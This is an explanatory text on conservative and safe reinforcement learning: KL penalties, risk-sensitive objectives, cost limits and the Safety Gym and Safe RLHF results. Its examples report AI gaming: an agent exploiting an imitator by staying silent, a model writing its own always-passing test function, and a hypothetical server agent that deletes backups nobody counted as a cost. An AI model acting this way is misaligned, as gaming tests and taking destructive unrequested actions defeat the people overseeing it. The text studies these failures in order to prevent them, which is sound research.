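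If the reference restarts a service with probability 0.99 and migrates with probability 0.01, and the rewards are 5 and 9, the optimal policy's odds of migrating are (0.01/0.99) · exp(4/β). It migrates about 36 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 3 per cent at β = 4. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of 0 whatever its reward. This does not rule out deletion if the reference imitates the company's records, where deletion makes up a third of all actions. With all four actions available and β = 1, the optimal policy deletes the backups 69 per cent of the time.

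In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a formula that combines the KL penalty with an ensemble. It replaces the reward with −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over the possible rewards. The result approaches the ensemble's mean as β grows and its lowest prediction as β nears 0. When β is large but finite, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the five predictions about B, the full formula gives 7.2 at β = 4 and 4.6 at β = 1. This reduces B's share from 3 to 1.7 per cent at β = 4, and from 36 to 0.7 per cent at β = 1. The lower β holds the agent less tightly to the reference but makes it much more pessimistic about the reward. If all five models wrongly predicted 9, the formula would also return 9 and would not correct the error.

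### What an imitator cannot rule out

A language model's reference policy is usually a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator may not rule out actions the imitated people would never take.

The problem arises partly because KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose a technician never wipes a customer's disk, and an imitator gives wiping a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence from technician to imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual training standard. An agent that wipes disks 1 per cent of the time matches the imitator exactly and incurs no penalty, even though the divergence from agent to technician is infinite.

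Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns unprecedented situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives each a prior weight of 2^-n, where n is its length in bits. For any such hypothesis, a second one predicts the same behaviour until some event first happens, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. The second hypothesis has less prior weight only because it takes extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for. If those come to 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the first's weight, and an agent that switches to the behaviour it predicts incurs a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

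More training data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly. Switching to total variation distance, another common measure, which adds up differences in probability, would not solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

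The theorem assumes an imitator that nobody can build and an agent capable enough to find the exploit. To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by the language model Mixtral. They rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies and used Mixtral as the reference model too. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, so they capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

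The agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, and once the silence was established, continuing it used almost none. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained Mixtral's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty turns stayed the same or rose.

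If an agent always shows a behaviour within a budget of 10 nats, that behaviour must have a probability of at least 1 in 22,026 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They did not count, but their judgement seems reasonable. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour within a small budget. It does not show whether harmful high-reward strategies would be as simple as silence, which Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify.

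In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter suspects that such strange outputs, though lightly penalised, would still look strange in a high-level summary, so checking summaries might catch them, but says this would need testing. A participant in another LessWrong thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggests that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could write fluent paragraphs that conclude it should cheat, and the whole plan would incur little penalty if each step were plausible under the reference model.

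Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If plausible hypotheses put the chance of wiping a disk at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0, the imitator uses 0, and an agent with a finite limit on its divergence from the imitator cannot wipe the disk. This works as long as the true description of the person stays among the plausible hypotheses. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model.

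### Whether a stronger penalty helps

A KL penalty can also fail if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can then gain unlimited measured reward with almost no divergence and no real benefit. Suppose one response in a million is overrated by 1,000. Raising its probability to 1 per cent adds about 10 to the average measured reward but only 0.08 nats of divergence. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have such heavy-tailed errors. If so, a KL penalty can still work for them, but the paper warns that future sources of reward might have such errors.

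Experiments from 2026 give little support for raising β as a remedy for reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at every one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by writing its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, the model cheated in up to 49.8 per cent of responses. A strong enough KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

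This trade-off follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which gives two responses the same probability if they have the same reference probability and measured reward, even if one is a real solution and the other a trick. A higher β limits how much training can raise the probability of either. It can even do harm when training would have reduced the cheating by itself. In one such setting, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

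*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the network have little effect on the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. It reports better results than a KL penalty across several tasks. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a case in which more conservative offline training, meant to keep a reasoning model close to its reference, increased reward hacking once the model began to learn online.

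## Aversion to risky outcomes

The count-based penalty takes only 1 point off the cheap provider (C), because 400 records are enough to estimate its average payoff with little uncertainty. But one use in ten still ends in an outage, and a company might accept a lower average payoff to avoid that. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning builds this preference into the objective by replacing the average payoff with a score that falls when payoffs vary or when the worst of them are very bad.

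### Four ways to score a gamble

A risk-averse agent can maximise E[U(X)] instead of E[X], where X is the payoff and U is a concave utility function. Concave means that each further unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. (Some researchers propose applying the same idea to an agent's resources as a safety measure.) Logarithms and powers are concave too, but Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that they cope badly with negative returns. Exponential utility avoids this problem:

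U(x) = −exp(−θx),

where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. At θ = 0.1, switching from A's certain payoff of 5 to C adds 0.24 to the agent's utility nine times in ten and subtracts 6.78 the tenth time, so the agent stays with A.

The entropic objective converts this utility back into units of payoff:

entropic value = −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θX)].

The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent values as much as the gamble. For C it is −10 · log(0.9e⁻¹ + 0.1e²), or about −0.7, so this agent would rather earn nothing than use the cheap provider. C's certainty equivalent approaches its mean of 7 as θ nears 0 and its worst outcome of −20 as θ grows. The agent values C and A equally when θ is about 0.037.

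The mean-variance objective is E[X] − (θ/2) · Var[X]. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives it as an approximation to the entropic value when θ is small. At θ = 0.01, C has a mean-variance score of 6.60 and an entropic value of 6.56. At θ = 0.1, the score is 2.95 and the entropic value is −0.7, because the variance doesn't reflect how lopsided C's payoffs are. The variance term also penalises unusually high payoffs. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in ten has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. At θ = 0.1 its mean-variance score is −35, so the agent refuses it, even though its entropic value is about 1.

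Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst stated fraction of cases, α. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give a formula for costs, which for payoffs becomes

CVaR_α(X) = max over w of { w − (1/α) · E[max(w − X, 0)] }.

The best w is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest, known as the value at risk. For C at α = 0.2, it is 10. One payoff in ten falls 30 short of this, so the average shortfall is 3 and CVaR is 10 − 3/0.2 = −5. Counting cases gives the same answer, because the worst 20 of 100 typical uses are 10 outages and 10 successes, which average −5. At α = 0.1, the worst cases are all outages, so CVaR is −20. The value at risk alone is a poor guide, since at α = 0.2 it would still be 10 if an outage's payoff were −2,000.

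| Action | Average | Mean-variance, θ = 0.1 | Entropic, θ = 0.1 | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: restart a service | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: migrate, taking the estimate as certain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C: use a cheap provider | 7 | 2.95 | −0.7 | −5 | −20 |
| D: delete old backups | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Scaling every payoff by the same factor can change an entropic agent's choice, but not a CVaR agent's. At the original stakes, an entropic agent with θ = 0.1 chooses A. With every payoff divided by ten, it values C at 0.66 and A at 0.5, so it chooses C. A CVaR agent's scores all shrink by the same factor, so it ranks the actions as before.

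### Why a risk-averse agent can choose the untested action

B ranks first in every column of the table. The agent treats its estimate of 9 for B as certain, so B appears to have no variance and no bad tail. A CVaR agent that avoids C because of its well-documented outage rate therefore picks B, the migration, which has only 4 records. Replacing the estimate with the recorded payoffs helps only if they include the bad outcome, and 4 records can easily miss it.

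An agent can avoid gambles it understands and still seek out actions it knows little about. For example, Fei and colleagues' algorithm for online learning uses an exploration bonus even for risk-averse agents.

Without B, every agent in the table deletes the backups, because D's recorded payoff never varies.

### Risk aversion over possible worlds

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis close the gap over B by applying the utility to the agent's beliefs. The agent gives each possible world μ a probability ξ(μ), works out its expected return in each one, and then treats the choice of world as the gamble:

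epistemic value = −(1/θ) · log Σ ξ(μ) · exp(−θ · E_μ[R]),

where R is the return. Hahami and colleagues' formula for an ensemble of reward models has the same form, with θ equal to 1/β.

Suppose the agent assigns an 80 per cent probability to migrations being worth 15 on average and a 20 per cent probability to their being worth −15 on average. The mean is still 9, but at θ = 0.1 the epistemic value of B is about −0.7, so the agent no longer migrates. C keeps its full value of 7, because its average is near 7 in every world that fits 400 records. The agent is wary of B but indifferent to C's outages, and it still prefers D, which is worth 8 in every world.

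Eriksson and Dimitrakakis contrast their objective with the average of E_μ[U(R)] over the same beliefs, which they describe as sensitive only to chance. This description seems too strong. If migrations returned exactly 15 in one world and exactly −15 in the other, both objectives would value B at −0.7. Averaging the utility of the actual return accounts for ignorance and chance together, so it also marks C down to −0.7. The failure to mark B down comes from discarding the beliefs and keeping only a single estimate.

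*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) generalises the approach to any measure of risk. With CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of worlds, for instance, B scores −15.

The experimental evidence from Eriksson and Dimitrakakis is weak. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Stepping into water ended the attempt with a reward of −10. A second, almost identical grid with its goal in a different place kept the agent uncertain. Over about 100 runs, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one and fell into the water about as often.

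In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's other test, the agent chose when to take a financial option whose price kept changing. Agents with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary learner, while the mildest setting, θ = 0.001, and a version with CVaR over worlds were both overly cautious. A larger θ should produce more caution, so this result is little evidence that θ controlled the behaviour. Noise may explain the result, since Eriksson and Dimitrakakis say that reducing their algorithm's variance is of the utmost importance.

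Even when it works, this caution disappears once the agent's beliefs settle on one world.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

An ordinary Q-value is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are. Distributional reinforcement learning instead predicts the spread of returns, often as a set of quantiles. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) describes how such methods derive a risk-sensitive policy from the predicted distribution. With ten equally spaced quantiles, C would have one at −20 and nine at 10. From this prediction, the agent can compute either the average, which is 7, or the CVaR for the worst 20% of outcomes, which is the mean of the lowest two quantiles, −5.

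To learn the 5 per cent quantile, the agent raises its guess by 0.05 of a step after each return above it and lowers it by 0.95 of a step after each return below it. For C, a guess between −20 and 10 rises by an average of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of a step per return and falls by an average of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so it drifts down to −20. For the 15 per cent quantile, the averages are 0.135 and 0.085, so the guess drifts up to 10. In tasks with many time steps, the agent compares its guess with a target, which is the reward plus a discounted return from the distribution predicted for the next state.

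Risk-averse Q-learning keeps one number per action but changes what the number means. Wu and colleagues work with a CVaR version with two loops. The inner loop estimates the threshold w, and the outer loop updates the Q-values using targets that depend on w. At the 20 per cent level, a payoff x below the threshold gives a target of 5x − 4w. With w = 10, each outage at C gives a target of −140 and each success gives 10. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these targets average −5.

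The weakness of this method is that it amplifies errors in w. If w is 11 instead of 10, the average target falls from −5 to −9. Wu and colleagues address this by adapting the step sizes and the allocation of samples during training. On a Bitcoin trading task with 856,000 samples, this reduced the remaining error in the Q-values' Bellman equation by about 85 per cent. On later data, the learned policy earned 23.6 per cent with about a fifth of the volatility of buying and holding, which earned 35.4 per cent.

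In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) avoid estimating a threshold by drawing a small batch of possible results for the same action and mixing the batch's average with its worst result. With batches of two, the worst result at C is an outage 19 per cent of the time, so its expected value is 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 20 = 4.3. Mixing this equally with C's mean of 7 gives 5.65, still above A's 5. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate of this mixture, but the agent needs a simulator or some other way to repeat the same step.

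The measured effects of risk aversion are small in these tests. On a task of assigning workers to eight jobs with fixed rewards, the risk-averse policy's average was 0.7 per cent lower and its standard deviation 3.8 per cent lower. On an eight-step bandit problem, they were 0.4 and 2.8 per cent lower. Ruszczyński and Zhang attribute the worker result to the difficulty of controlling risk in that problem. In some shorter bandit tests, the risk-averse policy also had the higher average, perhaps because caution compensated for a crude model.

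### Risk aversion as distrust of the odds

CVaR can also be derived by assuming that the agent cares only about the average but fears that its probabilities are wrong. Suppose an imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The opponent lowers the average most by applying the full multiplier to the worst outcomes first. Since α × 1/α = 1, the worst fraction α then takes up all the probability, and every other outcome gets none. The new average is the original average over that worst fraction, which is CVaR.

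For C at 20 per cent, the opponent may multiply the outage probability by 5, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5. The average is then 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5, as before.

The entropic value has a similar interpretation. Here the opponent may choose any probabilities but must add 1/θ times their KL divergence from the original ones to the agent's average. For C at θ = 0.1, the opponent's best choice is an outage probability of about 69 per cent. This lowers the average to −10.7 and adds about 10, so the entropic value is −0.7.

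Chow and colleagues extend the result for CVaR to tasks with many steps. The opponent may change the probabilities at each step, but the product of the multipliers along any path cannot exceed 1/α. If the agent uses C twice, the original chance of two outages is 0.01, and with α at 20 per cent the opponent can raise it to at most 0.05. Without the limit on the product, the opponent could apply a multiplier of 5 at each use and raise the chance to 0.25. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (2021) extends the connection to distributional methods and claims to be the first to do so formally.

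Chow and colleagues see CVaR as a unified way to handle variable outcomes and modelling errors, but its protection is limited. If the agent thinks a provider fails once in a thousand uses and the true rate is one in ten, the opponent must multiply the failure probability by 100 to correct the mistake, which only a CVaR at 1 per cent or below allows. Multiplying a probability of zero has no effect, so an agent that is certain of earning 9 from B gets 9 whatever the opponent does, and this kind of robustness doesn't remove the blind spot.

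### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent can abandon a risk-averse plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the server agent maximises CVaR at 20 per cent over the whole day's reward. On 10 days in 100, a power failure gives it a reward of −40 and it has no decision to make. On the other 90, it must choose in the afternoon between a restart, which gives 5, and a new provider, which gives 20 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise.

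In the morning, the agent considers the worst 20 of the 100 days. If it plans to restart, these are 10 power failures and 10 days at 5, which average −17.5. If it plans to use the provider, these are 10 power failures, 9 days at −5 and one at 20, which average −21.25. It therefore plans to restart.

No power failure has occurred by the afternoon, so the agent considers the worst 18 of the remaining 90 days. With the provider, 9 of them yield −5 and 9 yield 20, for an average of 7.5. That is better than 5, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the gamble. In the morning, power failures made up half of the worst cases, so only the worst 10 of the other 90 days counted. The afternoon calculation includes the worst 18 of those 90 days and is therefore less cautious.

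This is why the CVaR of a total return has no Bellman equation on the original states, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. The usual remedy is to extend the state with a variable that tracks what has happened so far. With it, the agent in the example would use 11 per cent (10/90) in the afternoon instead of 20. The provider then scores −2.5, and the agent keeps to the restart. Muni and colleagues develop a Q-learning method that uses such an extended state.

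Another remedy is to change the objective. Ruszczyński and Zhang call a risk measure time-consistent if, whenever one plan matches another at the current step and is at least as good from the next step on, it is also at least as good overall. Under mild conditions, such a measure must be nested, meaning that the agent scores the last step, treats that score as a payoff when it scores the step before, and so on. In the example, the agent would plan on the provider from the start.

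Nesting can be extremely conservative. If the agent uses C ten times, the worst 20 per cent of the totals average about 27, since ten outages in a row are very unlikely. Nested CVaR applies the full penalty at every use and gives 10 × (−5) = −50. Over 100 uses, the ordinary CVaR of the total is about 570, above the 500 from always restarting. An agent that considers the total would therefore switch to C for a long enough run, while an agent using nested CVaR never would.

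The entropic objective avoids this conflict in tasks without discounting. Fei and colleagues give its Bellman equation, which uses the entropic value of the next state instead of the usual average.

Aversion to ignorance raises the same difficulty. Benyamine and colleagues consider measures that depend only on the distribution of returns across possible worlds and that never decrease when the return rises in every world. They prove that, if the true world stays fixed, only the worst case and the best case always satisfy Bellman equations on the original states. Even the average can violate them. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, its chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.5. Its true average value is about 1.39, but applying the Bellman equation once to that value gives 1.35. The equation gives a machine that has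 survived a step the same value as a new one, although survival is evidence that the machine is sturdy.

### The data that rare losses require

Estimating a tail takes far more data than estimating an average. After 400 uses of C, the standard error of its average payoff is 0.45. CVaR at 20 per cent multiplies the effect of each outage by 5, so its standard error is 2.25. Reducing that to 0.45 would take 25 times as many records, or 10,000. At 1 per cent, CVaR depends on only the worst 4 of the 400 records, and 4 is also the number of records the agent has for migrations.

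Learning can be much slower in tasks with many steps. Fei and colleagues study regret, the total value that an agent loses while it learns. They prove that, for the entropic objective, any algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the total number of steps taken during learning must have regret that grows exponentially with the strength of the risk preference and the length of the task. Ruszczyński and Zhang's guarantee for their batch method contains a factor of N^(H−1), where N is the batch size and H is the number of steps in the task. This factor is 128 for a batch size of two and a task of eight steps. The guarantee is an upper bound, so the agent may learn faster in practice.

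The losses that matter most may not appear in the data. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10, except for one use in a thousand, which gives −100. Its mean is 9.89, but its entropic value at θ = 0.1 is about −31. There is a 67 per cent chance that 400 records contain no such loss. In that case, an agent that relies only on those records would score the action at 10 under every objective in the table and prefer it to all four of the original actions.

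## Limits on expected cost

A risk-averse agent avoids outages only because they lower its reward. If the company sets the penalty for an outage too low, the agent will still use the cheap provider (C) too often, and the right penalty is hard to guess. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable number of outages, and the training algorithm finds the penalty for each one.

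### Reward, cost and limit

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studies a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, which optimises one of them while keeping the others within limits. A constrained decision process adds a cost function and a limit d to the usual states, actions and rewards. The expected cost of a policy π, written J_c(π), is its expected sum of costs, just as the expected return J_r(π) is its expected sum of rewards. The agent's task is to

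maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit. If the designer discounts costs as well as rewards, harms that occur late hardly count towards the limit.

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d).

Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L and changing λ by the rule

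new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (J_c(π) − d)).

The penalty grows while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

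### The server agent with a limit on outages

Suppose the server agent can only restart a service (A) or use the cheap provider (C), each outage has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.05 outages per decision. If the agent uses C with probability p, its average reward is 5 + 2p and its expected cost is 0.1p, so p can be at most 0.5. The best policy uses C half the time, which gives an average reward of 6 and an expected cost equal to the limit.

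This policy implies λ = 20. With a penalty of λ per outage, C scores 7 − 0.1λ, which equals A's score of 5 when λ is 20. The multiplier also measures how much reward is lost under a stricter limit. Lowering the limit by 0.01 would reduce C's share by 10 percentage points and the average reward by 0.2, a loss of 20 for each outage avoided.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a penalty with the best λ gives the same optimal value as the limits themselves, provided that some policy stays strictly below every limit. In this example, always restarting is such a policy. The highest L that any policy can reach is 7 at λ = 0 and 6.5 at λ = 10 or λ = 30. It is lowest at λ = 20, where it equals 6, the best reward within the limit.

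A fixed penalty would almost never produce the half-and-half policy, because the agent always uses C at λ = 19 and never uses it at λ = 21. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump in an experiment. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but was required to stay inside a narrower region. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward and incurred massive costs, while with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

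Adjusting λ during training can make the policy oscillate. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 60, and the agent always takes the action with the higher score. For seven rounds it uses C, which causes outages at twice the permitted rate, and λ rises by 3 per round. At λ = 21 the agent switches to A, λ falls back to 18, and the agent returns to C. It then alternates between the two, so its average outage rate over many rounds approaches the limit, but every second policy exceeds it. Real training changes the policy more gradually, but *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training oscillated near the limit for most of the algorithms it compared, which made a consistently safe policy hard to find.

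### Actions without a recorded outage

Once migrating (B) and deleting the backups (D) are available again, the limit no longer affects the agent's choice. Neither action has a recorded outage, so both have an estimated cost of 0. The agent migrates every time and λ falls to 0. If B were not an option, the agent would delete the backups. Even a limit of zero outages would rule out only C.

B's cost estimate comes from only 4 records, which could easily miss a risk of outages. A designer can guard against this by applying the limit to a high estimate of the cost, such as the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. That bound on the outage rate is about 53 per cent after 4 uses with no outages and about 0.7 per cent after 400. An agent that used these bounds would migrate about 8 per cent of the time and delete the backups the other 92 per cent. The company has excellent evidence that deletions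 don't cause outages, but it never told the agent to count lost backups as a cost.

### An average, a probability or every run

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes limits that a designer can place on the expected cost, the probability that the total cost reaches some level, the CVaR of the cost, or the expected cost in each state.

The choice matters even for the server agent. Suppose it chooses between A and C 100 times a day, with a limit of 5 expected outages a day. It could toss a coin before each decision, or toss once in the morning and repeat the same action all day. Both policies average 5 outages and earn 600. But the chance of 10 or more outages in a day is about 3 per cent with separate tosses and 27 per cent with a single toss. A 5 per cent cap on that chance would rule out the single toss.

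The company could also demand that no day has more than 5 outages. The agent can comply by using C until the fifth outage and then restarting services for the rest of the day. It would still earn about 599 on average, so the stricter limit barely reduces its earnings here. The agent can follow this policy only if its state includes the number of outages so far. If even one outage is unacceptable, counting outages doesn't help, because every use of C has a 10 per cent chance of causing one.

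Like CVaR, limits on averages can conflict with step-by-step planning. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy under such limits may violate Bellman's principle, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits on each run avoid this problem. Even so, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe a limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted approach.

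### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method is meant to produce a policy within the limit only by the end of training. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the policy within the limit, or close to it, throughout training. At each update, CPO uses recent experience to estimate how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the KL divergence from the current policy below a small number δ. The KL condition is needed because the estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the current one. If no change meets both conditions, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

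Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound gives no information unless ε is below about 0.07.

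In the experiments, CPO kept the cost near the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. On the circle task, the four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its costs then jumped, because running increased the reward for violations faster than the penalty weight λ could rise. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

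### Benchmarks

Ray and colleagues reached a different conclusion about CPO when they tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. A robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it touches or enters something unsafe, and the cost limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The averages below cover 18 environments and are relative to PPO, a standard algorithm. Both PPO and TRPO ignore the costs.

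| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost about two thirds or more of the reward. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors for CPO's violations. Their version of CPO also left out a learned predictor of unsafe states that Achiam and colleagues had used to tighten the limit. Plain PPO learned to walk with a four-legged robot called Doggo, but PPO with a Lagrangian earned an average reward of 0 with the same robot, so some of the compliance came from failing at the task. Small differences in the table mean little because each environment had three training runs and the settings were tuned by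 hand.

Later work has not established which method is best. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) set the limit to zero in Safety Gym and found that ordinary constrained methods still had small violations, while its own method had none by the end of training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reused Safety Gym's robots and added tasks such as keeping below a speed limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reports that its method enforces constraints more tightly and performs better than earlier methods that learn from the current policy's experience.

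The CRAX benchmark runs up to 200 times faster than comparable ones, so Tomilin and colleagues could test seven safe-learning methods with ten training runs each. They again used a cost limit of 25 per episode. No method was best across all tasks, and they consider the problem of learning safe policies from camera images largely unsolved.

### Reward and cost models for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a cost limit to a language model. Crowdworkers labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model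 on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was trained to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead. This allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 would offset one with a cost of 9. A safety margin makes the limit stricter but still allows this.

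After three rounds of training, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the model also became more helpful. Part of the improvement probably came from new attack prompts added in the later rounds. A comparison from the first round gives more direct evidence for the adjustable penalty, which balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

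The limit can only be as accurate as the cost model. A version trained on data from all three rounds disagreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels on about one test response in seven. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example involving a jailbreak scene in a user's book. A Safe RLHF cost model scored a harmless response at 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the paper's own model scored it at 0.05. The paper criticises learning from rankings because one of two harmless responses must then get the higher cost. This can't fully explain the 0.80 score, because Dai and colleagues also trained on safety labels, which push the scores of both responses below zero.

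Several newer methods still need some measure of harm, but they change the limit or the way a model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. Its own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response.

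### What a limit can and cannot make an agent avoid

Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that an agent can learn costs from human data, as it can learn rewards, and that costs are more likely than rewards to carry over to new tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This argument is good when the same harms recur across many tasks, but it doesn't help with the backups if nobody thought of them. Measures of side effects are meant to fill that gap.

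An agent also has to learn what the limit forbids. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods with no model of the environment and no store of past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym still incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost over all of training. The server agent learned about outages from records of the company's 40 or so past outages. For a harm that must never happen, there may be no such records, and an agent learning by trial and error would have to cause the harm to learn about it. Someone would have to supply the rule in advance or let the agent learn in a simulator.

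Still, anyone with access to the logs can check whether an agent keeps to a stated limit. Over 400 decisions, a limit of 0.05 allows 20 outages on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so an auditor who counts 40 can be confident that the agent is breaking the limit. OpenAI suggests that developers could use such measures in their tests and governments in safety standards. An auditor has no comparable number for checking a general reluctance to take drastic actions. An agent that has deleted every backup can still pass an audit that counts only outages, so the company could add lost backups as a second cost with a limit of zero. This would rule out D and let the auditor count lost backups too.

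## Planning for the worst plausible world

A cost limit protects the backups only if someone has thought to count their deletion as a cost. An agent that plans for the worst plausible world doesn't need a list of harms, as long as some of the worlds it considers contain harms that nobody has described. Older versions of this idea don't include such worlds, and under them the server agent still deletes the backups.

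### Robust decision processes

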